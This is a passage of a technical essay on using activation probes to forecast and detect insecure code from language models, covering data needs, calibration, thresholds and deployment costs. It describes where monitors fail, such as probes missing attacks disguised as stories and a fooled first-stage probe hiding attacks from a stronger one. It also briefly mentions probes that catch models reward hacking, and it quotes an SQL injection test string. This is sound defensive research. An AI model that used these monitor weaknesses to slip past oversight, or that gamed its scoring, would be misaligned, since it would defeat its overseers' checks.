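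The models' written verdicts were nearly useless for comparing versions, because they were the same for both versions in 72–97% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Larger models have the same weakness. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 gave both versions the same verdict in 80% of pairs and GPT-5.2 in 87%, usually "vulnerable". A verdict works like a threshold on a score, so when most of the score comes from code that the versions share, both versions tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. Language models can still find vulnerabilities, and Melo and colleagues note that they have discovered previously unknown ones in real systems, where the models have access to much more than one function.

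Wiryadi's probes did much better on single functions than Melo and colleagues' did, with AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.85 on 152 held-out SVEN functions. The most likely reason is the types of flaw tested. All four CWEs used in training involve outside input reaching a sensitive operation, and SQL injection, the largest group, often involves a string visibly joined together within a short function. Many flaws in C are subtler and sit in longer functions. In Wiryadi's preliminary runs, the probes did no better than chance on the types of flaw found mostly in C and C++.

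However, those 152 functions have the same four CWEs as the training set. Wiryadi doesn't report an AUROC for single functions with unseen types of flaw. If the 89% share from the model above also applied there, win-rates of 61–67% would correspond to AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.56. The share could be quite different for Python, but an alarm for unfamiliar flaws would have to overcome this. Wiryadi says the main step still needed before deployment is a detector with an absolute threshold.

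### Comparing edits and candidates

When a coding agent edits existing code, a monitoring system can compare the new version with the old one. Melo and colleagues suggest using their direction this way in code review, to flag edits that move the activations towards the vulnerable side. Suppose the customer lookup already uses a placeholder, and a developer asks an agent to let users search by city as well. If the agent rewrites the query as a joined string, both versions are still short database functions, so subtracting the old score from the new one removes most of what the scores share and makes the increase easier to see.

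Comparing code before and after an edit is probably the best use of the signal, but nobody has tested this on agents' edits. Most edits neither add nor repair a vulnerability, and a direction that responds to added or removed code might flag many of them. A fair test would need many ordinary edits as well as security fixes.

Another option is to have the language model write several versions of a function and keep the one with the lowest score. How well this works depends on how much of the code-specific level the versions share. In the model above, the score ranks two versions correctly 87.5% of the time if they share all of it, 80% if they share 90% of the variance in level, and 70% if they share half. Independent attempts at the same task can differ in structure, libraries and naming, so they may share much less than a function and its repaired version do.

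Experiments on code correctness suggest this can be a serious problem. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, took correct programs and inserted a single fault into each. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use software libraries, a difference-of-means direction computed from these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind 83% of the time. When they used it to pick the correct program from four independent candidates, it succeeded 19.6% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. On HumanEval, the same procedure succeeded 47.6% of the time. So a direction that separates minimal edits may or may not help to choose between independent attempts.

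Directions computed from independent attempts did better on BigCodeBench, at 56.7%. But the correct candidate was always the benchmark's reference solution, and the wrong ones came from language models, so part of this result may reflect the reference solutions' style. An earlier study, *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025), removed that cue by having each model write all ten candidates itself. Directions fitted on BigCodeBench then picked a working program slightly less often than random choice did, for all four models. On HumanEval, the results ranged from 85% for Qwen2.5-Coder, where random choice scored 65%, to 64% for OpenCoder, where random choice scored 77%. Few of the study's comparisons were statistically significant. The paper recommends using the score to compare code changes.

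None of these experiments concerned security. Choosing among candidates could work better for the customer lookup, because short functions written for the same request may differ little except in the query. This would be easy to test with prompts that produce vulnerable code in some runs and secure code in others.

A prompt-end probe can't choose among candidate outputs for the same prompt, because it gives them all the same score. It can compare prompts, though. The AUROC of 0.780 that Sternfeld and colleagues reported for SQL injection in effect measures how well their probes do this, because each probe was given only variations of one task. A possible experiment is to write a request in a few different ways, score each version before the model writes any code, and generate a program only from the version with the lowest predicted risk. This would take less compute than generating several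 programs.

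## How many labelled runs are needed, and how to test fairly

If a model produces a flaw in a share $p$ of its runs, collecting $m$ runs with the flaw takes about $m/p$ runs. At a base rate of 1%, collecting 500 vulnerable programs takes about 50,000 runs, and the oracle has to judge every one. If the oracle is an automated test, this mostly takes computing time. A human reviewer who needs five minutes per program would take more than 4,000 hours.

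The runs also have to come from many different prompts, because a hundred runs of the customer lookup give a probe that reads the end of the prompt only one example, though its label is precise.

### Cheaper ways to get positives

The most direct way to reduce the number of runs needed is to choose prompts that bring out the flaw. *CIPHER* (2026) gave seven models coding prompts about cryptography in insecure, neutral and secure wordings. Depending on the model, 56–89% of the outputs had at least one vulnerability. At 56%, collecting 500 positives takes about 900 runs. However, if most vulnerable runs follow insecurely worded prompts, a probe can score well by detecting that wording, which may be rare in real requests.

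Synthetic data is another option. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiment, doubling the positives with synthetic emails raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the real positives. Adding 10 or 20 times as many synthetic emails made these probes worse. For forecasting, a language model can write new prompts, but the monitored model still has to complete them and the oracle has to label the results.

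Keeping all the negatives also helps when positives are scarce. With one to ten positives, training with 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives gave an average AUROC 0.045 higher than training on equal numbers of each class. The advantage disappeared with 50 or more positives.

Training on so many negatives usually involves *reweighting*, which makes each positive count for more in the loss. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) sets the weight to the ratio of negatives to positives, times an adjustable factor. With 10 positives and 1,000 negatives, each positive would count 100 times as much as a negative, before that factor is applied. Reweighting prevents the fit from scoring almost perfectly by always predicting "secure", but it adds no information about the flaw.

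All these methods make the flaw look more common than it is, so the probe's probabilities come out too high. If $\pi$ is the real base rate and $\pi'$ is the share of positives in training, after any reweighting, the corrected odds are

$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{real}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{real}}} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{probe}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{probe}}} \cdot \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi'/(1-\pi')}$$

If a probe trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and secure runs gives a score of 0.8, and the real base rate is 1%, the corrected probability is only about 4%. The correction assumes that vulnerable runs in the training data resemble vulnerable runs in real use, and likewise for secure runs. This assumption holds when the classes are balanced by reweighting or by dropping secure runs at random, but it usually fails for elicited or synthetic prompts, so those belong only in the training set.

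### More inputs than examples

Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a linear classifier with $d$ weights and a constant can fit any labels on up to $d+1$ points, unless the points are specially aligned. On $2(d+1)$ points, it can still fit half of all labellings. A probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can therefore fit any labels on 4,097 runs.

A perfect score on 150 training examples is therefore not evidence that a probe works. Yu and colleagues trained each probe in Mixture of Corrections on 50 to 150 functions, so only the probes' accuracy on separate functions counts as evidence.

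Probes can still generalise from so few examples because the penalty keeps the weights small and because activations vary mostly along far fewer than 4,096 directions. Melo and colleagues compressed each activation vector to 50 numbers before fitting their classifiers, and using 100 numbers instead changed the AUROC by less than 0.01.

A dictionary of a million features looks much worse, but an L1 penalty helps a lot if only a few features matter. A standard result in statistics is that finding $k$ useful inputs among $d$ takes roughly

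$$n \approx C\,k \ln d$$

examples, where $C$ depends on the noise and is about 2 in idealised cases. For 20 useful features among a million, this gives about 550 runs. The logarithm grows so slowly that a million inputs need only 1.7 times as many examples as 4,096 inputs would for the same $k$.

The formula assumes that the other features contribute nothing, that the useful ones have clear effects, and that no useless feature closely tracks a useful one. Dictionary features often break the last assumption, because several can respond to nearly the same concept. Many are also rare. A feature active in 1% of runs would appear in only five or six of the 550, too few to learn its weight. The estimate is best treated as a minimum. It also doesn't imply that features need less data than raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for that advantage and didn't find it.

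### When more examples stop helping

How much data a probe needs also depends on how varied the property is. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. On Gemma 3 27B, the high-stakes probes improved little after 110–170 examples. The instruction-following probes needed at least 350, and with data from two of the four models that generated the conversations, they were still improving at 590.

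The instruction examples weren't much harder to learn from. Within a single kind of conversation, the probes made half their total improvement in the first 7 to 11 examples for all three properties. But examples of one kind of instruction failure, such as an unjustified refusal, were much less useful for predicting other kinds, such as contradicting a document.

Checkervarty turns this into a rule of thumb. Suppose a property covers $K$ kinds of example, and a probe trained on one kind has an average AUROC of $T$ on the others. Compared with learning a single kind, a mixed training set then needs about

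$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples. If the kinds are interchangeable ($T = 1$), $R$ is 1. If they have nothing in common ($T = 0.5$), $R$ is $K$. With six kinds of database request and a $T$ of 0.8, the training set should be three times as large. The rule was within a factor of two of the measured value in 20 of 27 cases.

Nobody has measured $T$ for forecasts of vulnerable code. Melo and colleagues found weak transfer between injection flaws and other types, which suggests that flaws behave more like instruction failures than like high-stakes situations. If so, the training set needs many examples of every kind of task and flaw that the probe should cover.

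### How uncertain a test score is

A small test set gives a very rough AUROC. Hanley and McNeil published the usual approximation for its standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of $A$ on $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. For a measured AUROC of 0.75, this gives:

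| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.60–0.90 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.06 | 0.63–0.87 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.68–0.82 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.72–0.78 |

If a test set has only 20 positives, using a hundred times as many negatives barely helps, so the rarer class largely determines how big the test set has to be.

In *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, the classes for one model were so imbalanced that always guessing the more common one was right 99.92% of the time. The validation set had at most 2,560 responses, so at most about two belonged to the rarer class. The probe was right only 93.83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was 96.91%. These figures are consistent with a probe that caught both rare cases and wrongly flagged about 6% of the rest. The rare cases also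 came from a single family of scenarios, and the paper warns that even narrow confidence intervals are not very informative in that situation.

The formula for the standard error assumes that runs are independent, but runs of the same task tend to turn out alike. If each task has $r$ runs and differences between tasks account for a share $\rho$ of the variation in outcomes, $n$ runs are worth roughly

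$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (r-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With Rahman and colleagues' figure for insecure code, $\rho = 0.57$, and ten runs per task, 500 runs are worth about 82. However many runs one adds, each task is never worth more than about 1.75 independent runs, so new tasks are much more valuable than repeated ones.

### Keeping related runs together

A test measures performance on new code only if the training set contains nothing closely related to the test examples. Melo and colleagues always kept a vulnerable function and its repaired version in the same set, and Wiryadi did the same with all the code from a software project. For forecasting, all wordings and runs of one task should stay in the same set.

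Whole data sources may also need to stay together when the data is split. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes to detect malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, with testing on one whole dataset at a time after training on the others.

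| Model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The drop varied a lot between datasets. When Fomin left a dataset out of training, the Llama probe's accuracy on it fell from 94.5% to 69.1% in one case and from 97.9% to 96.7% in another. Part of the drop in AUROC may be an artefact, because the second column pools scores from many separately trained probes whose scales can differ. Pooling can't explain the falls in accuracy on single datasets.

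A likely cause is that the probes partly learned to recognise datasets. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset was enough to determine the label. A separate classifier identified the dataset from Llama's activations 89% of the time. But the probes' accuracy also fell on datasets with both classes, so single-class datasets aren't the whole explanation.

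Fomin also checked which dictionary features depended on particular datasets. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama, 14 lost more than half their weight or changed sign when a dataset was left out of training. But removing those 14 barely changed the AUROC, because other features made up for them. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the data and removing the directions that identify datasets, and none came close to eliminating the gap.

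*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found even larger drops with probes trained on one malicious and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but the probes caught at most 31% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, a different collection. They also flagged most harmless rewrites of malicious prompts, such as "How to make a bread" in place of "How to make a bomb". These results are for a fixed threshold, so the probes' ranking of prompts may have held up better.

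Both studies classify prompts, but a forecasting probe could fail in the same way. If most of the risky coding tasks come from one benchmark and most of the safe ones from another, the probe can predict vulnerable code by detecting the benchmark's formatting.

### Shortcuts in vulnerability data

Collections of vulnerable code also contain shortcuts. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examined a set of about 40,000 snippets and found artefacts, including certain buffer sizes, that appeared in only one class. A detector trained on the set relied on combinations of such artefacts.

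Word counts alone are sometimes enough to score close to the best published vulnerability detector. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* reports results for a simple classifier trained on word counts, with no information about the order or structure of the code. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.86 on the BigVul dataset, compared with 0.96 for the best published detector, and 0.62 on Devign, compared with 0.68. On DiverseVul it reached only 0.11, compared with 0.48, so the problem is worse on some datasets than on others.

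Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, edited code to see what five neural-network vulnerability detectors had learned from SARD, a large and partly synthetic collection of programs. When the researchers removed the flaw from a vulnerable program, the detectors still classified it as vulnerable about 84% of the time. Adding a harmless line to every function, such as `if(0==1) return;`, lowered the recall of two detectors by 21 and 29 percentage points.

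SARD's files may explain the second result. In 326 of them, the "repair" adds a condition that can never be true, such as `if(5!=5)`, so a detector can learn that impossible conditions mean secure code. A probe trained on the same files could learn the same shortcut. The same kind of editing would be a good test for probes on finished code. For example, a tester could change only the joined string in the customer lookup to a placeholder and check whether the score falls.

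### Controls for a probe's score

A probe's AUROC is hard to interpret without a few comparisons on the same split:

- **Length.** Fit a classifier to the length of the prompt, and of the code if the probe reads code.
- **Word counts.** Fit another to the words in the same text. Wang and colleagues' word-based classifiers were usually more than 95% accurate on data like their training set, so the probes' near-perfect scores there said little about the value of activations.
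- **Shuffled labels.** Repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, with the labels shuffled across tasks. The average AUROC should be about 0.5, and a higher value points to a leak. Shuffling only among the runs of each task keeps each task's overall risk, so any AUROC that survives comes from recognising risky tasks.
- **Unseen flaw types.** Test on CWEs that are missing from the training set. A probe for one CWE can fail this and still be useful, but it shouldn't then be described as a general vulnerability detector.

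### A budget for SQL injection

Suppose a team wants a prompt-end probe for SQL injection in Python, and that 80% of the generated programs work and 15% of the working ones are vulnerable. Then 12% of all runs produce a working but vulnerable program. The 80% is based on Sternfeld and colleagues' tests, in which three models wrote working Python programs for 76–88% of the original prompts. The 12% is slightly below the range that Santos de Moura and colleagues found for the newest flagship models across many flaw types.

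1. Write 400 different tasks in which a function queries a database with outside input, and five wordings of each. None should mention security unless real users would.
2. Write a functional test and an injection test for each task. The tasks can share one database and one set of malicious inputs, but someone still has to check every test. At half an hour per task, this takes 200 hours and is by far the largest cost.
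3. Run the model once on each of the 2,000 prompts, with the sampling settings that developers will use, and discard the broken programs.
4. Assign whole tasks to training, validation and test.

| Set | Tasks | Working and vulnerable | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 240 | 144 | 816 |
| Validation | 60 | 36 | 204 |
| Test | 100 | 60 | 340 |

The training set is larger than most of Checkervarty's. If 144 positives are too few, the team can add prompts that elicit the flaw, but only for the training tasks.

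The test set is the weaker part. If its 400 working runs were independent, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a standard error of 0.04. With about four working runs per task and Rahman and colleagues' 57%, the standard error is closer to 0.06, giving a range of about 0.63 to 0.87. That would show that the probe beats guessing, but probably not a word-count baseline with an AUROC of 0.70. Halving the standard error would take about 400 test tasks. Ten extra runs on one wording of each test task would add only 1,000 runs and let the team estimate how much of the remaining error comes from random sampling.

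Rarer flaws require many more runs. If only 1% of working programs were vulnerable, getting 60 positives in the test set would take 7,500 runs, or 1,500 test tasks at five runs each. Making thousands of variants of a few tasks, as Sternfeld and colleagues did, takes much less work but doesn't test how well the predictor works on new tasks.

### After the model changes

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, changed the models in twelve ways, and tested the old probes on the new activations. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54%. Probes for personal information were the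 most fragile, and probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones were the least fragile.

The information was usually still there but in a different direction. Duan tried to repair 111 failed probes by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which needs no labels, and succeeded with all of them.

Realigning the activations after a model changes may not be enough for a forecast, because labels from the model's own runs can go out of date. Duan's labels are less affected because they mostly describe the prompt, and a prompt that contains personal information still contains it after the model changes.

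After quantization, the team can therefore reasonably keep the probe and rerun the 500 test prompts as a check. After fine-tuning or a switch to a new model, the team should rerun all 2,000 prompts, relabel the outputs and refit the probe. This takes far less work than the first round because the team can reuse the tasks and tests. A change to the system prompt or the sampling settings can also alter how often the flaw appears, so the team should then rerun at least the test prompts.

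## From a score to a decision

Suppose a probe gives a run of the customer lookup a score of 0.2. Whether to act on that score depends on how often runs with that score turn out to be vulnerable and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Calibration

A probe is *calibrated* if its scores match the observed frequency of vulnerable runs. For example, about 20% of the runs it scores near 0.2 should turn out to be vulnerable. You can check this by sorting labelled runs into groups by score and comparing each group's average score with its share of vulnerable runs.

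AUROC doesn't measure calibration. Halving all of a calibrated probe's scores doesn't change their ranking or the AUROC, but a run with a true risk of 20% now scores 0.1. Conversely, a probe that gives every run the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. The probes ranked conversations well, but their scores were mostly too low, and the size of the error varied between datasets. A common repair is to fit two numbers, $a$ and $c$, on validation runs:

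$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(a z + c)$$

Here $z$ is the probe's total before the sigmoid. The number $a$ spreads the scores out or pulls them together, and $c$ shifts them up or down. The ranking stays the same as long as $a$ is positive. If the validation runs contain a larger share of vulnerable code than real use does, the probabilities also need the base-rate correction from the previous section.

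### Setting the threshold

Let $C_{\mathrm{false}}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_{\mathrm{miss}}$ the cost of a missed flaw, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging a run with probability $p$ then costs $(1-p)\,C_{\mathrm{false}}$ on average, and letting it through costs $p\,C_{\mathrm{miss}}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{\mathrm{false}}}{C_{\mathrm{false}} + C_{\mathrm{miss}}}$$

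If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.05, and the run that scored 0.2 should be flagged. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the run should go through.

If a person has to review each flagged run, correct flags take time too. Suppose a review takes time $c$ and catches a share $r$ of the flaws. With $C_{\mathrm{miss}}$ also measured in time, flagging a run saves time on average when $p > c/(r\,C_{\mathrm{miss}})$. If a review takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of flaws, and a missed flaw takes 10 hours to fix later, the threshold is about 1%. If 15% of programs are vulnerable, most runs will be above that threshold, so the probe saves time over reviewing every run only if it can identify runs that are almost certainly secure. If there aren't enough reviewers to check every run above the threshold, they can start with the highest scores,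 and then only the ranking matters.

One can also skip the probabilities and choose the threshold that minimizes a weighted sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate on validation data. Kramár and colleagues did this for the probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini, giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. They may still have considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm, because the weights apply to rates and attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, these weights would imply that one missed attack is as bad as about 1,000 false alarms.

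Another option is to cap the false-alarm rate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. At the same threshold, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another dataset, 6.9% of harmless conversations from deployment data, and about 19% of harmless conversations from a company that specialises in attacking models (with a standard error of 9 percentage points). A team that wants a particular false-alarm rate therefore has to measure it on its own traffic.

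### How many flags are right

The table shows how a probe that catches 80% of vulnerable runs and flags 5% of secure ones would perform on 10,000 runs.

| Share of runs that are vulnerable | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 15% | 1,200 | 425 | 74% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 350 | 87% |

For misuse monitors, the base rate is usually 1% or less, because few users ask for help with cyberattacks. Vulnerable code is more common. The newest flagship models produced it in 13–28% of their programs on CWEval, though the rate across ordinary coding requests is probably lower.

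However, the probe in the table is much better than existing probes for vulnerable code. If the scores of vulnerable and secure runs follow normal distributions with equal spread, a probe needs an AUROC of about 0.96 to catch 80% of vulnerable runs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Sternfeld and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.78 for SQL injection. Under the same assumption, a probe with that AUROC would catch only 29% of vulnerable runs at the same false-alarm rate. About half of the runs it flagged would be vulnerable at a base rate of 15%, and about one in 18 at a base rate of 1%.

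### What a flag can trigger

How many false alarms a system can tolerate depends on what happens after a flag.

When a probe flags a run, the system can send the request and the finished code to a larger, stronger language model for review. A false alarm then adds only some computation and a short delay, so it is acceptable for the probe to flag a large share of harmless runs. McKenzie and colleagues consider false-alarm rates of 20–40% reasonable for a first filter of this kind.

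A security test that sends `x' OR '1'='1` to the customer lookup takes a fraction of a second, so a probe's false alarms hardly matter. But if the test already exists, a team might as well run it on every program. A probe is more useful for deciding which programs to check with a slow test, or with one that someone still has to write.

Sampling again after a prompt-end probe flags a prompt doesn't lower the risk, because the prompt is the same. Changing the prompt makes more sense, for example by adding an instruction to use parameters, which does little harm if the flag was wrong. A probe that reads the code can reject individual runs. If 30% of runs from a prompt are vulnerable, and the probe in the table rejects runs until one passes, about 8% of the accepted programs are vulnerable, and each takes an average of 1.4 runs. This assumes that the model sometimes gets the task right, which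 Rahman and colleagues' results suggest is often not the case. A system can also correct the activations, as Mixture of Corrections does.

**A human reviewer** who spends 5 minutes per flag would need 48 hours for the 575 flags in the table's first row, or 36 minutes for each vulnerable program among them. In the last row, it would be about 6 minutes for each. Human review therefore suits common flaws, or a second stage after a model has removed most of the false alarms.

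**Refusal.** When a false alarm leads to refusal, a developer with a legitimate request gets nothing. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model. They conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models they tested could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. Refusal is also a poor fit for accidental flaws. A correct flag on the customer lookup means only that the model is likely to write it badly, and the developer still needs the function.

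### Probes in practice

Most of the evidence on running probes comes from monitors that classify requests or conversations. It shows that probes are practical and how much compute they need, but not how accurately they can predict flaws in a model's output.

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on about 8,000 synthetic conversations, using activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical reports, tool use and social media posts about mental health. Pooling by attention weights, softmax weights and the mean worked best of the six rules they compared.

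The attention-weighted probe had an average AUROC of 0.916, close to the 0.929 that the 70-billion-parameter model itself achieved when prompted to classify the conversations. It also did much better than a classifier based on word counts. Still, single words could mislead it. It classified a harmless question about taking a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed "emergency". The probe improved with as few as 32 added labelled examples from the kind of data it would monitor.

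The probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly a millionth of the 16 billion or so that a separate 8-billion-parameter monitor needs. The probe's figure excludes the computation that produces the activations.

McKenzie and colleagues also combined the two kinds of monitor, using a probe to score every conversation and a language model to check those closest to the probe's median score. When the language model was a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, checking 40% of the conversations worked as well as having that model alone check all of them. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was a reasonable place to look for uncertain cases. In real traffic with few bad runs, the median score would belong to an ordinary harmless run, and the researchers don't recommend this selection rule for deployment.

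Anthropic studied a simpler arrangement in 2025. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained probes to detect requests for help with biological weapons. A cheap first stage passes anything suspicious to an expensive second stage, so the average cost per prompt is

$$C_{\mathrm{total}} = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of prompts that reach the second. Suppose the probe costs 0.1% as much as running the main model, and the second stage costs as much as the main model. If 5% of prompts reach it, monitoring adds 5.1% to the computation instead of 100%. In their tests, the best first stages cut the cost by more than a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy. But these classifiers read only prompts, and nobody had tried to attack them directly. An attacker who fools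 the probe never reaches the stronger model.

The probe would reduce reviewing less for vulnerable code. Under the same normal distributions as before, a probe with an AUROC of 0.78 has to flag 40% of secure runs to catch 80% of vulnerable ones. If 15% of runs are vulnerable, it would pass 46% of all runs to the second stage, so the amount of reviewing would fall by only about half. The reviewer would never see the 20% of vulnerable runs that the probe missed.

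Google's experience with Gemini shows how a probe can fail after training. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on long prompts that contained whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Probes that used attention weights alone missed 88% of the attacks in these prompts, doing almost as badly as mean pooling. Adding the maximum over short windows improved detection. Training on long prompts also worked, with 1.3% of attacks missed and 1.2% of harmless long prompts flagged, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

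The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected also flagged 7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity and missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of those attacks. They combined the two classifiers, using the probe's classification when its score was very low or very high and sending the cases in between to Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

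*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that checks the request and the response together. A linear probe screens every exchange, and a second stage combines a probe with a separate language model. In a test on live traffic, without blocking anything, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier system. It used less than a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that reads every exchange.

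Reflection AI's probe scores every token that Beam reads or writes. It caught 93% of harmful passages in test conversations, after training on about a million labelled passages. With 64 simultaneous users, it reduced the number of tokens served per second by 4.8% when it shared the model's hardware, and by 0.6% when it ran on its own processor. Sharing hardware also raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds, even though the probe needs very little arithmetic.

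Some newer monitors look for misconduct by the model itself, which is closer to forecasting flaws than classifying users' requests. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is exploiting a loophole in how its work is scored. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal traffic. Activation probes form the lowest layer, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, an automated investigation and a human response. However, a flaw such as a query built by joining strings is usually a mistake rather than the kind of misconduct these monitors detect.

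Developers who host their own models can use *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), an open-source library that runs probes while a model is generating. A probe can either hold up the next token until its result is ready or run in the background without slowing the response. A background probe suits flags that go to a reviewer. For a probe that can stop a run, the developer also has to decide what happens if the result doesn't arrive in time. Continuing is reasonable for a check on code quality, but stopping is safer when unchecked output could do serious harm.

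### Who can read the activations

A filter that reads text works with any model, but a probe needs the model's activations. Companies that offer models over the internet usually return only text, sometimes with token probabilities. So only the model's developer and anyone who runs an open model on hardware they control can attach a probe. A company whose programmers use a closed coding model can't add one, though the provider could run the probe and return the score with the code.

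The workaround is to have an open model read the text and to probe that model's activations, as Wiryadi did for finished code. The open model could also read the request before the closed model answers it. The forecasts across models by He and Jiralerspong make this plausible for the broad content of an answer, but it is unknown whether it works for security flaws.

The workaround also loses most of the saving in computation, because an 8-billion-parameter reviewer needs 16 billion operations per token with or without a probe. For the same computation per token, the team could instead run the whole reviewer fine-tuned as a classifier, and in McKenzie and colleagues' tests a fine-tuned model of that size did slightly better than the probes. A probe is still easier to retrain, and a single pass through the reviewer can serve separate probes for SQL injection, path traversal and any other flaw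 the team has labels for.
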